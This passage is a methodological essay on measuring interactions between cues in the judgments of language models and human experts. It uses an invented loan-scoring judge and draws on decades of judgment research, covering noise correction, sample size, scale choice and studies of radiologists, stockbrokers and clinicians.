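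Noise inflates each squared estimate, and the excess adds up when a researcher sums many small terms. The loan judge has one true interaction, worth 25 units of variance, and the other three possible interactions are zero. With one run per case, the four squared estimates sum to 37.5 on average, which is 50% above the true value. With four runs, the sum is 28.1. Subtracting the estimated noise variance divided by 8k from each square, where k is the number of runs per case, removes the excess. Some corrected values will be negative when the true value is near zero. The researcher should keep them, because replacing them with zero would raise the average again.

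Another way to remove the excess is to estimate the coefficient separately from two sets of runs and multiply the two estimates. Because the noise in the two sets is independent, the expected product is the square of the true coefficient. Feng and colleagues applied the same principle to verdicts by measuring agreement only between different calls, since counting a call's agreement with itself makes each phrasing look more distinctive than it is. The correction changed which of two judges seemed more sensitive to phrasing. With four calls per phrasing and order, the uncorrected scores were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3, and the corrected scores were 0.005 and 0.018. Qwen's answers had varied more from call to call, and part of that variation was included in the uncorrected score as an effect of phrasing.

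### Identical answers at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model draws its answer. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated calls usually agree. They can still differ because, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), servers often process one user's prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the makeup of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so close decisions are the most likely to change.

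Even perfect agreement between repeated calls would show only that the same text produces the same answer. Suppose one phrasing of the request gives an applicant a 60 percent chance of approval and an equivalent phrasing gives 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, the approval rates differ by 20 points. At 0, the model always approves the applicant under the first phrasing and never under the second, so repeated calls agree completely but the effect of phrasing grows to 100 points. Feng and colleagues describe this mechanism and found the same pattern in Qwen. When they lowered its temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls almost vanished, while the corrected effect of phrasing rose nearly fivefold.

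Temperature zero can also make false interactions look perfectly precise in a factorial experiment. If an odd phrase in the text of one loan case lowers the applicant's score by 8 points, and each coefficient is an average over eight cases, then every coefficient shifts up or down by 1 point, including the interactions. Repeating the call reproduces this error exactly, so the estimated noise is zero. Testing new phrasings of the case can expose the error.

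### How many calls

The number of cases is the product of the number of values each cue can take. Three cues make 8 cases with two values each and 125 with five. Eleven two-valued cues make 2,048. Phrasings, orders and repetitions multiply the total again. Feng and colleagues used 40 items, 48 phrasings, two orders and four calls for each combination, which comes to 15,360 calls for one model at one temperature.

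The number of calls needed also depends on the smallest interaction that matters to the researcher. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction at the usual 5 percent significance level, its coefficient must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With the loan judge's noise, and treating the noise variance as known, the requirements are:

| Interaction coefficient | Effect of income with a good history / a bad history | Runs per case | Total calls |
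|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 / 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 / 16 | 7 | 56 |
| 1 | 22 / 18 | 25 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 21 / 19 | 99 | 792 |

In a balanced design with two values per cue, an interaction coefficient is as precise as the coefficient for a single cue, so interactions are harder to detect only when they are smaller. Detecting an interaction half as large takes four times as many calls.

A researcher can save calls with a fractional design, which uses a carefully chosen part of the full set of cases, but some effects then become impossible to tell apart. Take the four loan cases in which the product of the three codes is +1: the applicant with all three strengths and the three applicants with exactly one. In these cases, the employment code always equals the income code times the history code. The estimated employment coefficient is therefore the sum of the employment effect and the income-history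 interaction, 5 + 5, or 10. In the other four cases, the employment code is always the opposite of that product, and the estimate is 5 − 5, or zero. The true coefficient is 5, so a researcher who used only one half would either double the effect of employment or miss it entirely, and couldn't detect the interaction from either half alone.

Larger fractions cause less confounding. Walwyn and colleagues describe an experiment on feedback to clinicians and hospital staff that tested six changes with 32 of the 64 combinations. The design could not separate three-way interactions from one another, but it confounded single effects and pairwise interactions only with interactions among four or more changes, which are usually small. Slovic had the brokers rate 128 of the 2,048 possible companies, so each estimate combined 16 effects. He chose the set so that the effects of single cues and pairs of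 cues were mixed only with more complicated interactions. Broker A needed ten and a half hours for the 128 companies, and at that pace the full set would have taken him 168 hours. A language model doesn't tire, and 2,048 short calls are often affordable, so there is less reason to use a fraction unless the cues are numerous or have many values, or each case is a long document.

### Many tests and few backgrounds

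Eleven cues form 55 pairs. If a researcher tests each pair at the 5 percent level and no interaction exists, about three will look significant by chance. Slovic tested the 55 pairs at that level and found five significant interactions for each broker. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false finding. It would remove all five of Broker A's interactions, including the one between trends in highs and lows, and four of Broker B's. That is probably too strict here, because two of the interactions appeared for both brokers in almost the same form, which chance would rarely produce.

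Some corrections are less strict than Bonferroni's. Holm's method, which Buecheler and colleagues used, gives the same protection and detects more. It compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5 percent divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the interactions it flags, so it suits a first search better than a final test.

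A researcher can also begin with a single test of whether all the interactions together improve the fit. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, discuss this approach for surveys in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes. They cite Liu and Shiraito's warning that the test produces more false positives when there are many terms and few respondents.

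Repetition creates a different risk because thousands of calls may cover only a handful of distinct situations. A loan file contains background details that aren't among the cues, such as the applicant's occupation and the purpose of the loan. The interaction may be strong with one background and absent with another. If its coefficient has a standard deviation of 3 across backgrounds, the average coefficient from six backgrounds and four runs per case has a standard error of 1.28. Unlimited runs would reduce that only to 1.22, while doubling the number of backgrounds would reduce it to 0.90. The simplest analysis estimates the coefficient separately for each background and treats those estimates as the data.

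Buecheler and colleagues measured the strength of sales claims by the extra price at which GPT-4o stopped favouring the product. They made 24 calls for each product pair at each price, but had only six product pairs. They estimated the interaction between expert endorsement and scarcity at 4.4 percentage points of price, with an interval from −5.9 to 14.6. Endorsement alone was worth 19.8 percent in a separate test, so the interval is consistent with a substantial interaction. They therefore reported no detectable interaction, but did not claim that the model simply adds the claims' effects.

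### Comparing the regressions on held-out cases

A regression with interactions always fits its own data at least as well as one without them, because it has more coefficients to adjust. Cross-validation gives a fairer comparison.

For the loan judge with four runs per case, a regression with only the separate cues has a theoretical average squared error of 53.1 on a new run: 25 from noise, 25 from the missing interaction, and 3.1 from imprecise coefficients. Adding the income-history interaction reduces the error to 28.9. Including all four possible interactions raises it to 31.3, because the other three terms only add imprecision. If the judge were additive, the regression without interactions would do best, with an error of 28.1 compared with 31.3 for the regression with all four.

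The choice of held-out data determines what the comparison can show. Holding out some runs of each case tests whether a pattern repeats for the same texts, so an effect caused by an odd phrase in one case will pass. To find out whether the interaction extends to other applicants, the researcher should hold out whole backgrounds, with all their cases and runs. Holding out phrasings tests whether the interaction persists when the cases are reworded.

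The final test should also leave out any cases that helped the researcher shape the experiment, since an interaction that looks large in a pilot may be due to chance. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, none of the test scenarios overlap with the materials used to develop the benchmark. The paper's balanced design combines three two-valued cues (a source's track record, the quality of its current evidence, and whether the reports are independent).

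Held-out error, like a variance share, is an average, so it can change only slightly even when a conditional effect is large in an uncommon kind of case. The researcher should therefore also calculate conditional effects on the held-out cases.

### Testing the method on known rules

Before trusting the result for a language model, a researcher can test the whole procedure on a short program whose rule is known. The program receives the same cases, applies the loan rule, adds noise with a variance of 25, and returns a score in the format the language model would use, so the test checks the code that reads the answers as well as the statistics. Over many simulated experiments, the estimated interaction should average 5, and 95 percent intervals should contain 5 about 95 percent of the time. The share of experiments that detect the interaction shows whether the planned number of runs is large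 enough.

Without its interaction term, the same program is additive, so any interaction the analysis finds is a false alarm. With four uncorrected tests at the 5 percent level, about 19 percent of experiments on the additive program will produce at least one false alarm. The additive program can also reveal problems with the answer format. For example, if the scale stopped at 70, the strongest applicant's score would drop by 10 points, and every interaction coefficient would shift from zero to −1.25.

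Researchers use such tests on related methods. Heiß and colleagues tested their method, which looks for interactions in any prediction model, on invented functions of nine variables, three of them pure noise. It worked for interactions between pairs but was less reliable when the variables were strongly correlated or when three or more interacted. A full factorial design avoids the correlations and lets researchers check the three-way term. Wang and colleagues simulated surveys with known effects and varied the amount of data, the noise and the number of true interactions, which shows where each method starts to fail.

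The method can also be tested on a real language model in a case where the true effect is known to be zero. Feng and colleagues gave different labels to identical phrasings, so the true effect of phrasing was zero. With two calls per phrasing and order, the uncorrected estimate for Qwen was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. For the loan judge, the researcher can add a fourth cue to the spreadsheet but leave it out of the prompt. Any apparent effect or interaction involving that cue must come from noise or a mistake in the analysis.

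These tests need to be repeated for each model. Buecheler and colleagues checked their neutral filler sentence by comparing it with another neutral sentence. GPT-4o treated the two as nearly equivalent. But Jev, a model that returns choice probabilities directly instead of writing text, chose the headphones with the filler in only 32 percent of trials when prices were equal. For Jev, replacing a missing claim with the filler would have added a new cue.

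## Why a linear model can fit a judge who combines cues configurally

A judge who only multiplies two cues can look almost perfectly additive. Suppose a language model grades an applicant's income and repayment history each as 1, 2 or 3 and multiplies the two grades. The table gives the score for each combination, with the prediction of the best-fitting weighted sum (2 × income + 2 × history − 4) in brackets.

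| | History 1 | History 2 | History 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| Income 2 | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| Income 3 | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

If the nine combinations are equally common, the weighted sum accounts for 92.3 percent of the variance in the scores. It is exactly right for five applicants and off by one point for the four in the corners. It fits well because multiplication gives each cue a large average effect. An extra income grade adds 1, 2 or 3 points to the score, depending on the history, and the weighted sum always adds the average, 2.

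An auditor who relied on this sum could still badly misjudge the effect of income. The sum predicts that raising income from 1 to 3 adds 4 points, but the true gain is 2 points for an applicant with the worst history and 6 for one with the best.

A sum fits some other configural rules less well. The judge in the lens model examples who gave points only for having both a high income and a clean record had an R_s of 0.82, so the best sum explained two thirds of the variance. This share falls as the judge requires more strengths. For k two-valued cues in a balanced design, it is k/(2^k − 1), which is 43 percent for three cues and 16 percent for five. Under an exclusive-or rule, which approves applicants with exactly one of two strengths, the sum explains none of the variance. High income then helps applicants with a blemished record as much as it hurts those with a clean one, so its average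 effect is zero.

### Rules in which more is never worse

Few lenders would use an exclusive-or rule. Under most plausible rules, a better value on one cue never lowers the score, whatever the other cues are. Such rules are conditionally monotone. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) argued that linear models predict so well partly because most tasks that researchers study have this form. He and Len Rorer simulated a range of nonlinear but conditionally monotone rules and found that linear approximations fitted them closely. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes later described linear models of judges as extremely successful in such settings, citing his 1974 review with Corrigan.

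The case of two cues, each coded +1 or −1, shows why. Under a conditionally monotone rule, a cue can't help in some cases and hurt in others, so the interaction coefficient can't be larger in magnitude than either cue's own coefficient. In a balanced design, a linear model without the interaction must therefore explain at least two thirds of the variance. It explains exactly two thirds when the rule requires both strengths.

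Dawes also described an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, who drew ellipses and gave each a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and grayness. Every term in this formula is a product of two cues, but an equally weighted sum of the three cues correlated with the values at 0.97.

Products of more than two cues are harder to approximate with a linear model. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, generated 1,000 random alternatives with uncorrelated cues ranging from 1 to 100. When the true value was the sum of the cues plus the products of all pairs, an additive model correlated with it at 0.985 for six cues and 0.990 for nine. When he replaced the pairwise products with a single product of all the cues, the correlations fell to 0.68 and 0.48. Both rules are conditionally monotone, so that property alone doesn't guarantee a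 good linear fit. Fischer concluded that others had read too much into Yntema and Torgerson's example.

Correlated cues can make the linear fit even better. Suppose half the applicants have a high income, half have a clean record, and the two cues correlate at 0.6. The best-fitting sum then explains 83 percent of the variance under the rule that requires both strengths, up from 67 percent when the cues are uncorrelated. The fit improves because applicants with exactly one strength, who reveal the difference between the rule and a sum, fall from a half to a fifth of the sample. Under exclusive-or, a sum still explains none of the variance.

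Correlations among cues can also make it hard to tell which cues a judge used. In *Low Dimensional Representations in Multi-Cue Judgment*, Zhao, Bhatia and Davis-Stober (2017) let 44 people learn how four advisers' stock predictions related to one another, then asked them to estimate prices from the predictions. One adviser's predictions correlated at 0.6 with each of the other three advisers' predictions, which were almost uncorrelated with one another. Given these correlations, estimates based on that adviser alone correlate at 0.996 with estimates based on the average of all four. The two rules fitted the participants' estimates almost equally well, with median log-likelihoods of −351.39 and −351.59, although a paired comparison across participants favoured the average.

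Dawes gave errors in the cues as another reason. Suppose repayment requires both an adequate income and reliable habits, but the loan file records each imperfectly. An applicant whose recorded income is just above the cutoff may actually earn less than the cutoff, so the best prediction changes gradually near it, and a very good record can partly offset a doubtful income. As the errors grow, the boundary between predicted repayment and default changes from a sharp corner to a nearly straight line. Dawes concluded that linear models are of great practical value but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit data too easily.

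### Prediction without process

Even an equation that fit the judgments perfectly would not establish what process the judge used, which is why Hoffman called such equations paramorphic. He didn't regard this as a defect, because he used "mental process" to mean only a functional relationship between information and judgments, and he thought a model described that relationship adequately if it predicted the judgments well.

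One of Hoffman's examples was a psychologist, D, who judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. D told an interviewer that two of the scores, for change and affiliation, mattered only when both were very high or both very low. Hoffman reported an equation based on D's account, with two products of scores and extra weight for extreme values. It correlated 0.88 with D's judgments, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't show that D combined the scores additively. The two products replaced four of the scores instead of supplementing them, so the equation tested only one guess at D's rule. A weighted sum would also have correlated above 0.9 with judgments made by many other configural rules.

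Prediction may be enough for an audit. A lender wants to know what score a new applicant will get and how that score would change if the applicant's income or name were different. Two rules that give every possible applicant the same score also give the same answers to those questions, so the lender doesn't need to choose between them.

This defence requires the equation to predict what happens when someone changes a cue, and a good fit to existing cases doesn't ensure that. The weighted sum for the multiplying judge gets such a prediction wrong, as its 4-point estimate shows. Regression weights can also mislead when the cues are correlated. Suppose a language model is given only an applicant's salary, while the auditor's spreadsheet lists household income and the partner's income. Salary is the difference between the two, so a regression on those columns predicts the scores as well as salary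 would. With correlations that Hoffman used to illustrate the problem, household income gets a standardised weight of 0.80 and the partner's income gets −0.57. An auditor might wrongly conclude from the negative weight that the model penalises applicants with well-paid partners.

### Cut-offs and priorities

Under a weighted sum, a high enough income can make up for any flaw in an applicant's record. Rules that don't allow this are called noncompensatory. A strict conjunctive rule requires an applicant to pass the cut-off on every cue, while a strict disjunctive rule requires a pass on at least one. A lexicographic rule, which is also noncompensatory, compares applicants on the most important cue and uses the next cue only to break a tie.

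Einhorn proposed smooth versions of the conjunctive and disjunctive rules in 1970, so that researchers could fit them by regression. To fit the conjunctive version, as Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, explains, the researcher takes logarithms of both the cues and the ratings and then fits a weighted sum. This is equivalent to multiplying the cues together, each raised to some power, so one very low value drags down the whole rating. In Einhorn's disjunctive version, the researcher chooses a point just above each cue's maximum and divides by the cue's distance from it, so one excellent value can raise the rating by itself. For two grades on a scale from 1 to 9, with equal powers and the point set at 10, the versions rank these applicants differently:

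| Grades | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Conjunctive (product) | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.11 |

Overall fit distinguishes poorly between linear and conjunctive models because a sum can closely approximate a product. Ogilvie had people rate 40 job applicants from six numerical cues and expected the conjunctive model to fit better when hiring the wrong person was costly. In the first experiment, it only matched the linear model in the high-cost condition. In the second, the two models fit equally well when costs were low and the cues had labels. Their correlations also measure different things, since the linear model predicts ratings and the conjunctive model predicts the logarithms of ratings.

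A few well-chosen cases can be more informative. With the income and history grades of 1, 2 and 3, a judge might approve an applicant with two 2s but reject both applicants who have a 1 and a 3. In any weighted sum, the score of the applicant with two 2s lies exactly halfway between the other two scores, so it can't pass a threshold that both of them miss. No set of weights can therefore produce these three decisions. An additive model with curved effects can, if its penalty for a grade of 1 is large enough. An additive score with severe penalties and a threshold can reproduce any conjunctive rule's yes-or-no decisions. An auditor who has only those decisions can't tell the two apart, but either will predict approvals equally well.

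To test for a lexicographic rule, the researcher can offer a choice between an applicant who is slightly better on the top cue and one who is much better on everything else, then keep shrinking the first applicant's advantage. A judge who uses a weighted sum will eventually switch to the second applicant, but a strictly lexicographic judge won't. The test needs cues with fine gradations. With three yes-or-no cues, weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same choices as a lexicographic rule, because the first weight exceeds the other two combined.

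### Averaging and shifting weights

Norman Anderson proposed that people form an impression by averaging pieces of information rather than adding them. Suppose a judge starts from a neutral impression of 50 and gives it the same weight as each cue. A repayment history worth 90 produces a score of 70. A second, mildly favourable fact worth 60 lowers the score to 66.7, whereas any favourable fact would raise it under an adding rule.

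If every case has the same cues and their weights never change, averaging is an additive rule, and analysis of variance can't distinguish it from adding. The difference appears when the number of cues varies. *Intuitive Numerical Prediction* (Birnbaum, 1976) explains that each cue in an average has less effect when there are more of them. In the example, raising a cue by 30 points adds 15 points when it is the only cue and 10 when there are two. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) point to another difference in how source credibility affects judgments. In an average, but not in a simple sum, a more credible referee should weaken the effect of what another referee says, because giving more weight to one leaves less for the others.

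Averaging becomes configural when the weight on each fact depends on how it compares with the others. Suppose a judge gives 70 percent of the weight to the worse of two facts and 30 percent to the better, and each fact is worth either 20 (bad) or 80 (good). Two good facts score 80, two bad facts score 20, and one of each scores 38. Improving one fact therefore adds 42 points if the other is good but only 18 if it is bad. Across the four combinations, a weighted sum of the two facts still explains 92.6 percent of the variance in the scores.

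This is configural weighting, in which a cue's weight depends on its rank among the cues in the case. In differential weighting, the weight depends only on the cue's own value. A differential judge who always gives a fact worth 20 a weight of 7 and a fact worth 80 a weight of 3 produces the same four scores. Adding a fact worth 50 distinguishes the two judges. The configural judge scores the pair of 20 and 50 at 29, and the pair of 50 and 80 at 59. To match both scores, the differential judge would have to give the fact worth 50 a weight of 3 in the first pair and 7 in the second, but in differential weighting a fact's weight can't change from one pair to another.

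Configural weighting is also hard to distinguish from multiplication. *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, a paper on how people judge the probability that two events both happen, shows that the two planes formed by configural weighting come close to the curved surface of the best estimates.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Analysis of variance also assumes that equal steps on the response scale represent equal steps in the judge's impression. Anderson raised an objection of this kind in a 1969 comment on Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer's method. Birnbaum (1972) pointed out that researchers usually assume that the response scale is linear, which lets them apply the test directly to the responses. If the scale isn't linear, an additive judge's responses can show an interaction.

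The same thing happens when a language model's log-odds are additive but an analyst works with approval rates. Here, high income and a clean record each add 2 to the log-odds.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strength | 0 | 0.50 |
| High income only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Clean record only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both strengths | 4 | 0.98 |

On the probability scale, high income adds 0.38 for an applicant with a blemished record but only 0.10 for one with a clean record, an interaction of −0.28. Conversely, probabilities of 0.50, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90 are additive, but their log-odds have an interaction of about 0.5.

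Memory researchers measure how often people recall an item but want to know about the quality of the memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that, depending on the curve connecting the two, an interaction in recall rates could persist, vanish or reverse in memory quality. If researchers assume only that recall rises with quality, they can interpret only crossover interactions, in which one factor's effect disappears or changes direction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call the other interactions removable, because the scale can be stretched, without changing the order of the responses, so that the factors' effects become additive.

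Garcia Marques (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, showed that in an experiment with two cues and two values each, the smallest of the three effects (the two cues' average effects and their interaction) is always uninterpretable. An interaction is therefore removable if it is smaller than both average effects, and a crossover if it is larger than either. By this test, Slovic's interaction between a stock's recent highs and lows was a crossover, if his estimates were right.

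The interaction in the invented loan judge's rule is smaller than the average effect of either income or history, so it can be removed by rescaling the scores without changing their order. Averaged over employment, the judge's scores for the four combinations of income and history are 80, 50, 40 and 30. Replacing them with 3, 2, 1 and 0 removes the interaction.

But when the third cue is included, this judge's policy is configural on every scale that preserves order. With a bad history, an applicant with a high income and short employment scores 35, the same as one with a low income and long employment. With a good history, the first applicant scores 75 and the second 55. An additive rule would require the same difference between the two applicants under both histories, and no order-preserving rescaling can make a tie and a gap equal. Fischer draws the general condition from measurement theory.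 An additive rule can reproduce a judge's ranking of cases with three or more cues only if the ranking of combinations of some cues doesn't depend on the fixed values of the rest. Factorial experiments with three or more cues can test this without extra cases, although noise makes exact ties hard to establish.

An interaction may be real even if rescaling the ratings can remove it. In *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, Birnbaum (1974) had 300 students rate how much they would like people described by two adjectives. A bad trait lowered the rating so much that the other trait made less difference. This interaction accounted for 5 percent of the variance, and a rescaling that preserved the order of the ratings reduced it to 0.4 percent. Some measurement theorists would therefore have attributed the interaction to the rating scale.

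Birnbaum tested that explanation by asking another 195 students to compare pairs of people directly. On a scale where 5 meant liking both equally, students favoured a loyal and understanding person over a malicious and understanding one with a rating of 7.58. When both people were obnoxious instead of understanding, the rating was only 6.37. If the traits simply added up, replacing "malicious" with "loyal" should have made the same difference in both comparisons. The test works even if the steps on the scale are unequal, as long as larger ratings mean larger differences in liking. 170 students gave more answers in the direction of the interaction than against it, and 12 did the opposite. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) also reject the rating-scale explanation and describe a more widely studied one, in which unfavourable information gets more weight.

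### Choosing a scale for a language model

Points are the natural scale for reporting effects on written ratings, because the lender acts on the points. But they are weaker evidence of how the model combines cues. Nobody knows whether the step from 8 to 9 reflects as large a difference in the model's judgment as the step from 5 to 6, and the top of the scale can compress the ratings of the best applicants. To test whether an interaction is a product of the scale, a researcher can check whether it is a crossover, or adapt Birnbaum's test and have the model rate the differences between pairs of applicants.

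Running the model repeatedly on the same case gives an approval rate for that case. Differences in approval rates show how many applicants a cue affects, so percentages suit a report on the practical harm of a policy. Log-odds are usually better for testing additivity, because percentages compress effects near 0 and 100 percent. However, log-odds are undefined when the model approves all or none of a case's runs, and very unstable when it approves nearly all or nearly none.

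Token log-odds avoid that problem if the researcher can read the probabilities directly. Loftus pointed out that when researchers know the exact curve relating a measure to the quantity of interest, they can convert the measure and analyse that quantity instead. They rarely know the curve for human memory, but they know exactly how a language model's log-odds become probabilities, because the log-odds between two answer tokens is the difference between the two scores that the network computes just before converting scores to probabilities. This makes log-odds the best default for testing whether cues add up in the model's output, though the computation that produced those scores may be far from additive.

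Reducing the output to a single decision can create an apparent interaction. Suppose the four applicants have log-odds of approval of −3, −1, −1 and 1, which are additive. At temperature zero, a model that answers with one of two tokens rejects the first three and approves the fourth. Anyone who sees only those decisions will infer a rule that requires both strengths.

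## What studies of human judges found

Experts often describe their own judgment as configural. A stock analyst may say that a price rise means little without knowing how heavily the stock traded. Yet when researchers fitted models to experts' judgments, weighted sums of the cues usually predicted the judgments well, and adding interactions between cues helped little. Researchers have disputed since the 1960s whether this result reflects how experts judge or how the studies tested them.

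### Radiologists and stockbrokers

In the 1968 study by Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer, nine radiologists judged from seven X-ray signs whether gastric ulcers were malignant. According to Slovic, the radiologists used the signs configurally in many instances, but a linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. Brown and Solomon (1989), in *Configural Information Processing in Audit Evidence Evaluation*, reported that all the interactions together accounted for about 10 percent of the variance, which they described as one of the highest totals in the psychological literature. Judges who are nearly additive can still disagree, because they can weight the same signs differently. These radiologists did disagree, and the researchers used a model fitted to each radiologist's judgments to trace the disagreements to differences in how they used the signs.

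Slovic's two stockbrokers also differed. Broker A had recruited Broker B because their approaches seemed similar, yet their ratings of the 128 invented companies correlated at only 0.32. The price-earnings ratio was among the three strongest cues for both. A's other two were near-term prospects and the quarterly earnings trend, while B's were the yearly earnings trend and the profit margin trend.

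How configural the brokers look depends on the measure. Interactions explained only 7 percent of the variance in A's ratings and 5 percent in B's, but made up 27 and 19 percent of the summed effects. Slovic also suggested counting the separate effects of two interacting cues as configural, which raises the figures to 36 percent for A and 85 percent for B. That method is too generous, because it would make the invented loan judge 93 percent configural even though most of that judge's response to income and repayment history is additive.

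The form of the interactions is more informative than any of these totals. A high dividend yield raised Broker A's rating of a stock when profit margins were falling and lowered it when they were rising. When shown a graph of this, the broker explained that a good dividend compensates for poor earnings prospects, whereas a company with strong growth prospects doesn't usually pay a large one. The explanation is sensible, but the broker gave it after seeing the result, so it is weak evidence of what the broker was thinking while rating the stocks.

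The interactions that the two brokers shared are harder to dismiss. Both brokers' judgments showed interactions between sales volume and the trend in a stock's recent highs, and between sales volume and the trend in its recent lows. Slovic noted in his introduction that many analysts claim volume qualifies price changes in this way. If the brokers' significant interactions had fallen at random among the 55 pairs of cues, the probability that both brokers would have both of these interactions would be less than 1 in 10,000. This calculation somewhat overstates the case, because Slovic had not formally predicted these two pairs.

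### The averages from 259 tasks

The two early studies had eleven judges between them. Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis covers nearly 320,000 judgments from 78 works that appeared between 1954 and 2006. Its unit is the task environment, meaning one set of cases with a known criterion, and the typical environment had about 19 judges. Across the 259 environments, achievement averaged 0.55. The other terms of the lens model equation had these averages:

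| Term | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Environmental predictability (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Linear predictability of the judge (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unmodelled agreement (C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

People did fairly well on these tasks, mostly by weighting the cues about right. Using the overall averages, everything the linear models missed adds about 0.02 to achievement (0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60), so any configural skill the judges had hardly improved their accuracy.

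That conclusion is narrower than saying the judges were additive. An R_s of 0.80 leaves 36 percent of the variance in the judgments outside the weighted sum, and C measures only how far that remainder agrees with the remainder in the criterion. Many experimenters generated their criterion from a weighted sum plus random error. Such a task had no interactions for a judge to learn, so C had to be near zero. Noise can also keep C low when a judge has learned a real configural pattern. If that pattern makes up a tenth of the variance the linear model leaves unexplained in both the judgments and the criterion, and the rest is unrelated noise, C is only 0.10.

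Experts had an average C of 0.17, which adds about 0.06 to their achievement, given their other averages. This could be configural skill, but experts may also respond to information that the researchers didn't record. Overall, experts were no more accurate than novices. Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for R_e and C, experts differed from novices only in applying their policies more consistently.

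The task made more difference than expertise. Matching averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more. Achievement was also higher when the cues should have been weighted equally (0.66) than when each cue should have been given more weight than all the less important cues combined (0.51).

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The lens model equation shows that a linear model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. Judgment researchers call replacing the judge with such a model "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. In the meta-analysis, the models' average accuracy (G R_e) was 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the models were more accurate in every category of task and judge they examined, but they cautioned that only a test on new cases can establish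 the advantage.

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction make the same person judge the same patient differently on different occasions. These errors are unrelated to the patient's condition, so they can only lower accuracy. A linear regression over many cases averages them out and keeps the weight the judge gives each cue, but it also discards any valid nonlinear effects or interactions between cues in the judge's policy.

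For his data on 29 psychologists and 861 patients, the equation's terms give the gain and the loss for the typical psychologist and for a composite judge made by averaging all 29 ratings of each patient.

| | Accuracy of the judge | Gain from applying the weights without deviation | Loss from discarding the rest | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.31 |
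| Composite judge | 0.35 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.33 |

Averaging the judgments of 29 people had already removed most of the noise from the composite, so a model of the composite could remove little more, and it did slightly worse than the composite itself. This supports Goldberg's explanation and shows that the part of the judgments the model discarded contained some valid information.

In one clinic, with 181 patients, the typical psychologist's accuracy was 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the weighted-sum model. About half of the psychologist's accuracy came from the part of their judgments that the model missed. In the smallest clinic, with 42 patients, that part lowered accuracy.

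The composite also shows that the variance a linear model missed was not all random error. In the clinic with 200 patients, a linear model missed about 29 percent of the variance in a typical psychologist's ratings and 12 percent in the composite's. If the misses had been independent errors, averaging 29 people's ratings would have cut them to about 2 percent, so the psychologists must have shared some pattern that a weighted sum can't express. That pattern could have been an interaction between scores, but curved responses to single scores would have the same effect, and so could the rating procedure, which forced every psychologist's ratings into the same bell-shaped distribution.

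Successful bootstrapping is therefore poor evidence that judges combine cues additively, but it does count against the claim that configural judgment makes experts more accurate. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who collected these ratings, chose the task because clinicians believed that the difference between psychotic and neurotic test profiles was highly configural. A formula that added three test scores and subtracted two others had an accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the most accurate of the 29 psychologists.

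### What experts learn to weight

For decades, analysts of Meehl's data found no systematic difference between the experienced psychologists and the trainees. According to *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of the same ratings, earlier searches for nonlinearity failed because researchers lacked good nonlinear models. Its alternative model is a weighted sum of a patient's scores plus a term for their scatter.

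Ganzach used the scatter term to compare the 13 staff psychologists with the 16 trainees. He reasoned that clinical training directs attention to pathology, so experts should give extra weight to whichever scores look worst. Both groups rated patients with scattered scores as more psychotic than a weighted sum would predict. The effect was stronger among the experts, whose scatter coefficients averaged 0.162, compared with 0.105 for the trainees. The coefficient was significant for 25 of the 29 judges, and the other four were all trainees. The two groups gave the individual scores nearly the same weights.

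An earlier experiment by Ganzach found the opposite pattern among social workers. Social workers and laypeople recommended how far to intervene in child abuse cases, and the social workers gave more weight to the favourable facts. If a father's attitude to the child was adequate and the mother's was poor, the father's counted for relatively more. Ganzach attributes this to social work theories that stress a family's strengths. The two professions differed in opposite directions, each consistent with its training, so together the results are better evidence for learned configural judgment than either alone. Curved scales for single cues could still explain both results if training also changes how seriously experts take extreme values.

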